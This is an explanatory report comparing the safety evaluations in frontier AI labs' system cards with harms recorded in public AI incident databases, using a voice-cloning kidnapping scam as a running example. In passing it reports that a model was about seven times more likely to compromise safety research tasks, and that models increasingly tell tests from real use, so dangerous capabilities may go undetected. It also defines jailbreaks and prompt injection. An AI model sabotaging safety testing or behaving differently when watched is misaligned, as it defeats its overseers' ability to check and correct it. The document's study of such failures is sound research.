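# Which AI harms get safety evaluations and which get reported

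## What are safety evaluations, system cards and incident records?

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, usually before release. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish many of the results in documents called system cards. After release, journalists, victims, courts and the editors of public databases create incident records, which describe cases in which an AI system allegedly hurt someone. A harm can take up many pages in one of these sources and hardly appear in the other. Anyone who wants to know whether labs test for the right things has to compare the two, and the first difficulty is the terminology.

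### Hazard, risk, harm and incident

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a frontier system is safe, uses terms that safety engineers had settled long before AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. For example, software that can copy a voice from a short recording is a hazard. The harm is the fright and the loss of money that a parent suffers when a scam caller sounds like her child. A common, modest harm and a rare, catastrophic one can therefore pose similar risk, and people who disagree about what to test often disagree about how to weigh probability against severity.

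An incident is an event in which harm happens or, on some definitions, nearly happens. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed a definition for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under this definition, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Deliberate misuse counts as use, so fraud with a cloned voice is an incident even if the software worked as its maker intended.

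The definitions differ on near misses. Perset and Aranda class them as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is a narrower use of "hazard" than the engineers'. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports, counts them as incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes the database's definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, an entry records that someone plausibly reported a harm, even if no investigator has confirmed it.

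### One scam in two records

In February 2025 a woman in Colorado answered a call from a local number and heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing. The callers pretended to have kidnapped her daughter, and the woman wired $2,000 to Mexico. The police could not trace the callers or the money.

This is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1008*. Its main fields are a short description, a date (a placeholder, since the press account gave only "a Monday evening in February"), and the parties. The harmed parties are the mother, the daughter and the general public. The deployer, meaning whoever used the system, is "unknown scammers". The editors could identify the developer only as "synthetic audio generation technology developers". Under implicated AI systems, they list the unnamed voice software together with the money-transfer services Western Union and MoneyGram. The entry is based on one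 Wall Street Journal article. Other entries draw on more sources. The one for a similar case in Arizona in 2023, for example, gathers reports from several outlets.

The OECD runs its own monitor of AI incidents, where an entry from May 2026 closely resembles the Colorado case. In OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), a mother in Martinez, California, wires thousands of dollars to callers who imitate her daughter. The monitor tags the harm as economic and psychological. It classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard because the loss occurred, according to a short AI-generated justification in the entry.

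A test of the same harm before release examines the model itself, for example by measuring how well it can copy a voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists the usual methods, including a similarity score from software that judges whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Human listening tests remain the gold standard because the automatic scores often miss rhythm, emotion and emphasis, a considerable weakness when the scam depends on a sobbing voice.

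The other thing to measure is whether the product stops people from using the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a section on "unauthorized voice generation" that shows what such a test looks like. OpenAI allowed the model to speak only in preset voices that it had made with actors. A classifier, a second program that sorts inputs into categories, compared the audio with the chosen voice while the model was speaking and blocked the output if the two did not match. OpenAI tried the classifier on samples that included other preset voices, clips in which the model had slipped into the user's own voice, and an assortment of human recordings. It reported that the system caught 100% of meaningful deviations, and it judged the remaining risk minimal, while conceding that unintentional voice generation was still a weakness of the underlying model. (OpenAI has since moved to a newer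 generation of voice models, which it documents in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).)

Both records can be accurate. The 100% figure comes from one company's tests of one safeguard on its own product. The Colorado callers may have used software from a developer that had no such safeguard. Because nobody identified the software, nobody can say which developer's tests should have caught the problem.

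### Kinds of safety evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes evaluation as measuring the performance or impact of an AI system. A safety evaluation measures risks of harm, or harm that has already occurred. In what the paper calls a directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a risk, turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against some standard of "safe enough". Measurement alone cannot determine whether the risk is acceptable. In the voice test, for example, OpenAI picked unauthorized voices as the risk, measured the share of deviations caught, and judged that what remained was minimal.

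Capability tests measure what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on almost all of the hacking exercises they were given. A high score means that the hazard has grown, but these tests don't measure whether anyone will use the ability to do damage.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when people talk to it or give it tasks. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model very rarely refused harmless requests in the areas tested. Anthropic also found that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and could improve in some areas of child safety. The company says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt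 (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation on its website) and is working on a training fix for future models.

Red-teaming is more open-ended. Testers act as attackers, or as careless or unlucky users, and try to make the system fail. In the last phase of work on GPT-4o, OpenAI had 65 red-teamers hold real-time spoken conversations with candidate versions of the model through its phone app. They were asked to look for unexpected capabilities, assess new risks and stress-test the safeguards. Red-teamers can find problems that a benchmark's designers didn't anticipate, but what they find depends a good deal on who they are and what they think to try.

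### What a system card is for

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. They grew out of the model card, a short document that researchers proposed in 2018 to explain what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with extending the cards from models to whole systems. Meta argued that risk arises in the finished product, with its data, filters and interface, and that describing the model alone leaves out part of that risk.

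Frontier labs' cards are now long. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI said its GPT-4o card was meant to provide "an end-to-end safety assessment", covering both present-day safety problems and what it calls frontier risks. Companies don't use a common format. Google publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that the lack of a standard will confuse anyone trying to compare products.

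The company that built the model also writes its system card. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that public information rarely lets a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. This limits what readers can infer when a card omits a harm, because the company may never have tested for it, or may have tested for it and left out the result.

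### Seven domains of risk

Sorting tests and incidents into the same categories requires a scheme that neither labs nor database editors designed for their own purposes. The broadest candidate is the AI Risk Repository, based at MIT. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by merging existing classifications of AI risk (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The March 2026 version draws 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

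| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | An image generator asked for "a house of worship" draws only Christian churches |
| 2. Privacy and security | A model memorises personal data during training and later reveals it to a stranger |
| 3. Misinformation | A chatbot gives false medical information and a user acts on it |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Criminals clone a voice to fake a kidnapping |
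| 5. Human–computer interaction | A lonely user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Automation makes a line of work worse paid or less secure |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | An AI agent pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want |

The domains overlap. A lab's tests of a model's hacking ability could count towards domain 4 if the worry is criminals using the model, or domain 7 if the worry is the ability itself. Which domain the tests are assigned to changes how large a gap looks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether independent readers would sort the same risk the same way. Their repository records which risks people have written about, but not how likely or severe those risks are, so it is a poor guide to which ones do the most damage.

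A separate scheme in the repository sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database automatically classifies the Colorado scam under both schemes. It places the scam in domain 4, subdomain "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and labels the harm as caused by a human, intentional, and occurring after deployment.

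### Three levels at which to study a harm

Knowing the domain of a harm does not show where to look for evidence of it. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish three layers, each including more of the surrounding context than the one before. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) is one of the later papers to adopt this scheme.

The level of capability concerns the system and its parts in isolation. For the scam, that means how closely the software can match a voice and whether a filter blocks the attempt. The level of human interaction concerns what happens when people meet the system, such as whether a frightened parent would believe the voice over a poor phone line, or whether someone with no technical skill could produce it in an afternoon. Finding out takes experiments with people or observation of real use. The level of systemic impact concerns institutions, the economy and society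 at large. If voice cloning becomes cheap and common, total losses to fraud may rise, and people may stop trusting phone calls from relatives. Companies that identify customers by voice are also at risk. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) cites experiments in which synthetic speech got past voice authentication on WeChat and Amazon Alexa.

The boundaries between these levels are gradual. A red-teaming exercise examines capability, but it can also show how much effort an attacker needs, which concerns interaction. Weidinger and colleagues hold that capability tests are indispensable but insufficient, because context determines whether an ability leads to harm. When they surveyed published evaluations of generative AI in October 2023, most were at the capability level and only four covered audio. Those counts are old, but the mismatch between evaluations and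 incidents is more durable, because an incident, almost by definition, occurs at one of the other two levels, where someone has interacted with the system or felt its effects.

### Why the comparison is hard

Tests look for harms that could happen, while incident records cover harms that already have. If a lab finds a danger and fixes it, the incident record will look the same as if the danger had never existed. Many tests and few incidents may therefore mean that the testing worked, that the lab was worrying about the wrong thing, or that the harm is still to come. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that checks before release cannot prevent every incident, partly because some capabilities are discovered only after deployment. Tests are also getting harder to trust. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,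 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

A test also covers one model, or one product built on it, while an incident often involves several parties. The Colorado case involved a maker of voice software, the callers, the phone network and a money-transfer service. Any of the other three might have been a better place to stop the fraud than the software maker. Asking whether "the" developer tested for it assumes that a single developer could have prevented it.

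Labs choose which safety tests to run, and incident databases depend heavily on what the press chooses to cover. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that the OECD's monitor takes its cases from reputable news outlets selected by web traffic. Richards and colleagues say that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics of the AI Incident Database. Bengio and colleagues find that harm from AI-assisted scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity is limited. A test typically produces a rate, such as the share of attempts that a filter blocks, while a database produces a count of events with no denominator. For example, nobody knows how many cloned-voice calls people received for each one that reached a newspaper.

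### Two explanations of a gap

If, after all these allowances, a harm still turns up often in incident records and seldom in tests, testers may have deliberately given priority to other harms. Their time is limited, and because risk includes severity, it can make sense to use that time on something that has never happened but could kill many people, and to leave frequent, smaller harms to the police, consumer regulators or other researchers. Bengio and colleagues openly made a similar choice when they narrowed their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition had covered, because other assessments deal with them.

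The rival explanation is that the tests reflect the standpoint of the people who choose them. Weidinger and colleagues write that "evaluation is never neutral", because someone has to decide what to evaluate. Those who decide mostly work at or with the labs. Their training, fears and commercial interest in the outcome may lead them, even unintentionally, to overlook harms that fall on people unlike themselves or that are hard to measure with the tools they have.

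Both explanations can be true of the same lab, and even of the same gap, but they lead to different expectations. If priority is the reason, a lab should be able to give its criterion, and the harms it passes over should score lower on it. If standpoint is the reason, the untested harms will have something else in common, such as who suffers them or what expertise is needed to study them.

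## Which harms do frontier labs test for?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish test results on harms ranging from biological weapons to bad health advice. Only a few of these tests can delay a release or restrict who gets the model. The others inform readers of the system card, and in the cases described below, a poor score on these led to a patch at most.

### What two system cards contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The close dates make the two cards convenient to compare, though both companies have released updates since. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

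The table sorts each card's sections into the seven risk domains. "Measured" means that a harm has its own test section. The OpenAI column covers the nine sections before the company's "preparedness" assessment and the three categories of severe risk that OpenAI tracks in it.

| Risk domain | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Measured: harmful requests, child safety, social bias, political even-handedness | Measured: harmful requests, safety of users under 18. No section on bias |
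| 2. Privacy and security | Measured: prompt injection. No section on personal data | Measured: prompt injection, jailbreaks. No section on personal data |
| 3. Misinformation | Measured: factual errors, election integrity | Measured: factual errors, answers to health questions |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Measured: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, misuse of agents, influence campaigns. No section on fraud | Measured: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack. Part of a broader test: fraud, planning of violent attacks |
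| 5. Human–computer interaction | Measured: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating | Measured: simulated mental-health conversations |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | No section | No section |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Measured: alignment, automated AI research, evasion of safeguards, model welfare | Measured: alignment, monitorability, AI self-improvement |

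A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developer and users intend. Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Model welfare concerns whether the model has experiences or interests that matter in their own right.

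Both cards have results in six of the seven domains, which is broader coverage than the labs' public emphasis on catastrophe might suggest. But one test is enough to fill a cell, so the table makes the coverage look more even than it is. The table also doesn't show that the labs differ on what counts as a safety matter. OpenAI treats performance on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, as a safety matter and reports it in a section that also covers mental health, while Anthropic reports it among the capabilities (page 198).

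Broad tests of harmful requests can also cover harms that have no section of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released three weeks after Fable 5.1, mentions requests about illegal substances, and longer conversations about biological weapons, surveillance and influence operations. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, when working as an agent, handles requests to commit fraud or help plan a violent attack more safely than its predecessor did. This shows that OpenAI tested for fraud, but the summary gives no rate and does not distinguish between types of fraud, such as fake invoices and fake kidnappings.

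### Tests that can hold up a release

The tests with the most serious consequences are part of a lab's safety framework, its written policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates models High or Critical in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

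OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra, for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because of the rating, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards for the release. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that the company's two November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also rated Critical for cyberattack and High for biology and chemistry, and that only GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for self-improvement.

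Even in these categories, some tests do not count towards a rating. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of biology tests for the High level and another for Critical, followed by a group of "additional informational assessments". It also has informational groups for cyberattack and self-improvement.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It therefore released the model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Fable, the version for the general public, blocks a range of biology questions, including some from legitimate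 researchers.

These decisions involve a lot of judgment. Anthropic also has a threshold for harmful manipulation. In its test, a version of the model without safeguards plans and runs a covert influence campaign in a simulation. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the second tier of that threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (scores are so near the top that it can no longer separate strong models) and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but a test that can't give a clear pass or fail is of little use for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

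Whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research is still disputed. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was not causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the evaluation group METR had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He criticizes Anthropic's method, writing that "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," but thinks most of the company's decisions on thresholds are good ones.

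The company can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the policy changes for August. An update may tighten or loosen a threshold, but either way the same company sets it, runs the test and decides whether the model has reached it.

### Tests that labs only report

Poor results on everyday harms have had milder consequences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite its weaker handling of suicide and self-harm, relying mainly on a changed system prompt to address the problem. It also released Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the results. Those instructions help people who use the website, but a business that builds a chatbot on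 the same model writes its own system prompt and may leave them out.

Anthropic likewise reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. It also reports that, of the models it compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often when acting as an agent without the usual production safeguards. Anthropic released that model as well. These release decisions may have been right, since a small decline from a high level may do little damage and delaying a release has drawbacks too. But readers have no stated limit to judge them by, as they do for biological weapons.

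Simula's researchers complain that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports such declines inconspicuously, beneath a reassuring headline, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. One of their examples involves misalignment, which Anthropic's framework does cover. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic still released the model. Including a harm in a framework therefore guarantees little more than that the company has to make a formal decision about it.

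### How much deeper the framework tests go

Page counts are a crude measure of depth, but the differences are large. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the tests on chemical and biological weapons take up pages 17 to 32. Cyberattacks get 14 pages and alignment gets 49. Suicide and self-harm get about three pages, child safety about two, and disordered eating about one. The chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, which contains most of the tests of everyday harm, is 18 pages long, compared with 27 for the chapter on the model's own welfare. Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risk does not account for the length of the welfare chapter.

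OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra similarly covers health, mental health and factual errors on pages 17 to 19, and alignment and monitorability on the next 51 pages.

Frontier labs have tested for biological harms for some time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations, covering 16 pages, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, an early-2025 model. They included a trial of whether the model helped people plan the acquisition of a bioweapon, red-teaming by experts from the consultancy Deloitte, and several sets of virology questions with human scores for comparison. The institute rated Google DeepMind's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It found no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1.

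Outside testers also focus mostly on the severe risks. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, but it includes sections on external testing under automated AI research, cyberattack, attacks on agents, and alignment. Its chapter on safeguards and harmlessness has no such section. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the outside evaluations before the preparedness assessment come from the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research, and cover alignment and monitorability.

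Outside testing can change a model before its launch. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the launch. One of its tests asks for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused these requests when OpenAI's separate biology filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been protected anyway, but that protection no longer depended on the filters alone. It would be useful to know whether outside suicide-prevention specialists would also find something to fix if they had the same three weeks.

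The tests also differ in whether real people take part. Anthropic recruits people to work with the model in its biology trials. For mental health, OpenAI uses what it calls adversarial user simulations, in which software plays a difficult user. Simulation is a reasonable choice here, since a lab shouldn't try out an unreleased model on people who are actually suicidal, but it gives less direct evidence of how the model affects people at risk.

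### A weapons trial and a fact test

Anthropic's biology trial is an example of a deep evaluation. In the round for Mythos 5.2, whose results Mowshowitz quotes at length, participants used the model to work on a scenario involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. Graders then scored the participants' reports.

Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the work seven or eight times faster. The participants' answers and the graders' estimates both depend on judgments of what would have happened without the model, and participants who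 have just had a lot of help may overrate that help.

The work was fast, but no report in this round or an earlier one has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its minor variations on existing work were. Anthropic concluded that it is highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging novelty and telling which technical details matter. That is close to the line between CB-1 and CB-2, since the model saves people weeks of work but doesn't supply the judgment of a rare expert. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but points out that nobody outside the company knows what feasibility score would have changed that conclusion.

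By comparison, the test of factual errors in the card for Mythos 5.1 takes up about a page. The model answers factual questions without looking anything up, and may decline to answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, which penalizes incorrect answers, was slightly lower, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

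A net score, such as right answers minus wrong ones, can hide an increase in false answers. Suppose the old model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong out of 100, and declines the other 20. It scores 40. A new model that gets 66 right and 27 wrong scores 39, but it gives users about a third more false answers. Whether users are worse off depends on whether they check the answers and on whether they asked about something like a football result or a drug dose. The biology trial tried to measure what people could do with the model's output, while the fact test measures only the output.

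### What the safety frameworks commit labs to

A framework determines which tests carry a formal consequence, so it matters how companies decide what goes into one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted each one, and scored every company on every criterion. They published the supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 scores.

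Overall scores are low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 54%, so companies seem able to improve their frameworks by adopting what others already do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural because the field is young, whereas aviation had decades to learn from its accidents.

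Risk identification, or how a company finds the risks it should worry about, is the part of the study most relevant to coverage. The median score was 16%, and a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would score only 47%. The frameworks tend to concentrate on categories the company has fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. The frameworks therefore provide no obvious way to add a harm that first comes to light in a news report or a coroner's court.

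The study also found that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. This makes it hard to defend or criticize a company's choice of harms. For example, a lab that says it tracks cyberattacks because their expected damage is greater than that of fraud would need to put both on a common scale of probability and severity, which the frameworks mostly lack.

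The commitments also aren't firm. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation, and several measure their own risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards for everyone. The frameworks are also gaining legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to provide a framework. Companies therefore have some reason to make few commitments.

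The study scores documents, and it acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it has written down. The table above is evidence that some do more, since Anthropic and OpenAI both test for many harms that are not severe enough for their frameworks. The scores therefore do not measure how many harms a company tests for.

### How other companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on what they do as well as what they promise. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies. The evidence ran up to 3 June, before most of the models discussed here were released. The grades for risk assessment and "current harms" were as follows.

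| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute gives three companies a C+ for risk assessment but puts OpenAI narrowly ahead because its evaluations are broader and its outside testers more varied. It praises Anthropic's tests of automated research and misalignment, and notes that Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models to its framework. Meta has published more detail on how it identifies risks. The institute criticizes xAI's testing most harshly, citing "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including no data on automated AI research. The reviewers also found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision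 about release.

This index separates dangerous capabilities from current harms in much the same way as the labs do. Its risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the company tries to draw those capabilities out, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and outside scrutiny. The institute grades current harms separately, using mostly public benchmarks together with indicators for matters such as user privacy, watermarking and the handling of major incidents. So a company could run excellent tests for bias or self-harm and barely raise its risk assessment grade.

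Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fail on risk assessment but score higher than Meta on current harms. This is presumably partly because outsiders can run a public benchmark on a company's model even if the company publishes nothing, whereas a company gets no credit for a dangerous-capability test it keeps to itself.

### Harms without a measured result

Socioeconomic and environmental harm is the clearest gap in the two September cards. Neither has a section on job losses, energy use or the effect on people who make a living from creative work. Anthropic does report, on pages 191 to 195, how well its model does office, legal and other professional tasks. Those scores bear directly on which jobs the model could take over, but Anthropic presents them as capabilities and treats higher scores as improvements.

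There is also no section on whether the model reveals personal data from its training, or on military use, which Future of Life Institute's reviewers singled out as an emerging harm. Anthropic's card has a section on bias, but none of the first nine sections of OpenAI's card is about bias. OpenAI mentions fraud as part of a wider test. Testing a model before release might not reveal much about military use or job losses anyway, because those harms depend so heavily on what armies and employers do with the model.

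A harm can be missing from a card for ordinary reasons. The Fable 5.1 card has no voice-cloning test because Claude outputs only text, and OpenAI covers its voice models in a separate card. A company may also run tests it never publishes. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports, and a lab that tests whether its model will help with a crime may prefer not to describe the questions.

Good published results also call for careful reading. Six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI wrote in the change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the remaining failures and the signs that the model can tell when it is being tested.

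## Which harms do incident databases record, and which do they miss?

Companies write their own system cards, but the public record of harm from AI depends mainly on journalists. Researchers usually draw on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. Together they describe thousands of cases, but they are less useful for judging how common each kind of harm is, because many harms get no news coverage and those that are covered are not a random sample.

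### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, but a small group submits most of them. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The submissions are mostly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or search for coverage in other languages. Editors check each submission against the database's definition and group all reports about one event under one number. If a family sues a year after a death, editors normally add the lawsuit to the existing entry.

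The OECD mostly uses software to find and classify AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor retrieves the groups tagged with AI topics. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. Another model writes the title and summary and assigns the harm type, using three articles from outlets that rank highly in their own countries. Finally, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The monitor analyses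 about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives two different averages, 10 and 30, for how many of these are labelled incidents or hazards.

The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, so a later article about an inquest or a trial is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend.

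AIAAIC works more like the AI Incident Database, with people choosing the cases. It often dates an entry only to the month or year.

The three collections overlap, so adding up their totals would count many events twice. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged them, removed duplicates and screened out OECD reports in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 from the OECD alone.

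Even without duplicates, the number of entries is a poor measure of harm, because each incident counts once regardless of its severity. In November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database featured a Taiwanese romance scam in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. It also featured a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. Entries can also appear long after the harm starts. The scam began in 2022, and prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026, so the entry appeared about four years after the scam began. That delay is unusually long, since the typical gap between the start of a harm and its date in the record was 117 days where Allmendinger and colleagues could find both dates.

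### How the MIT tracker sorts the entries

The AI Incident Database covers incidents ranging from robotaxis to fake celebrity adverts, but it lacks a single structure that would make trends easy to see. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds such a structure to 1,600 of the database's incidents. A language model reads the reports on each incident and classifies the incident by domain, subdomain and cause, using the AI Risk Repository's two schemes.

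The tracker then rates how bad the harm was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights. Ten come from an existing scheme by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each incident gets a rating for every type on a five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic. "Negligible" also includes cases with no reported harm of that type. A fake kidnapping could cause both financial loss and psychological harm, so the counts for the 13 types add up to more than the number of incidents.

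The severity ratings in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) are not very reliable. Two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on every scheme after the team improved the model's instructions, though for severity that level was low.

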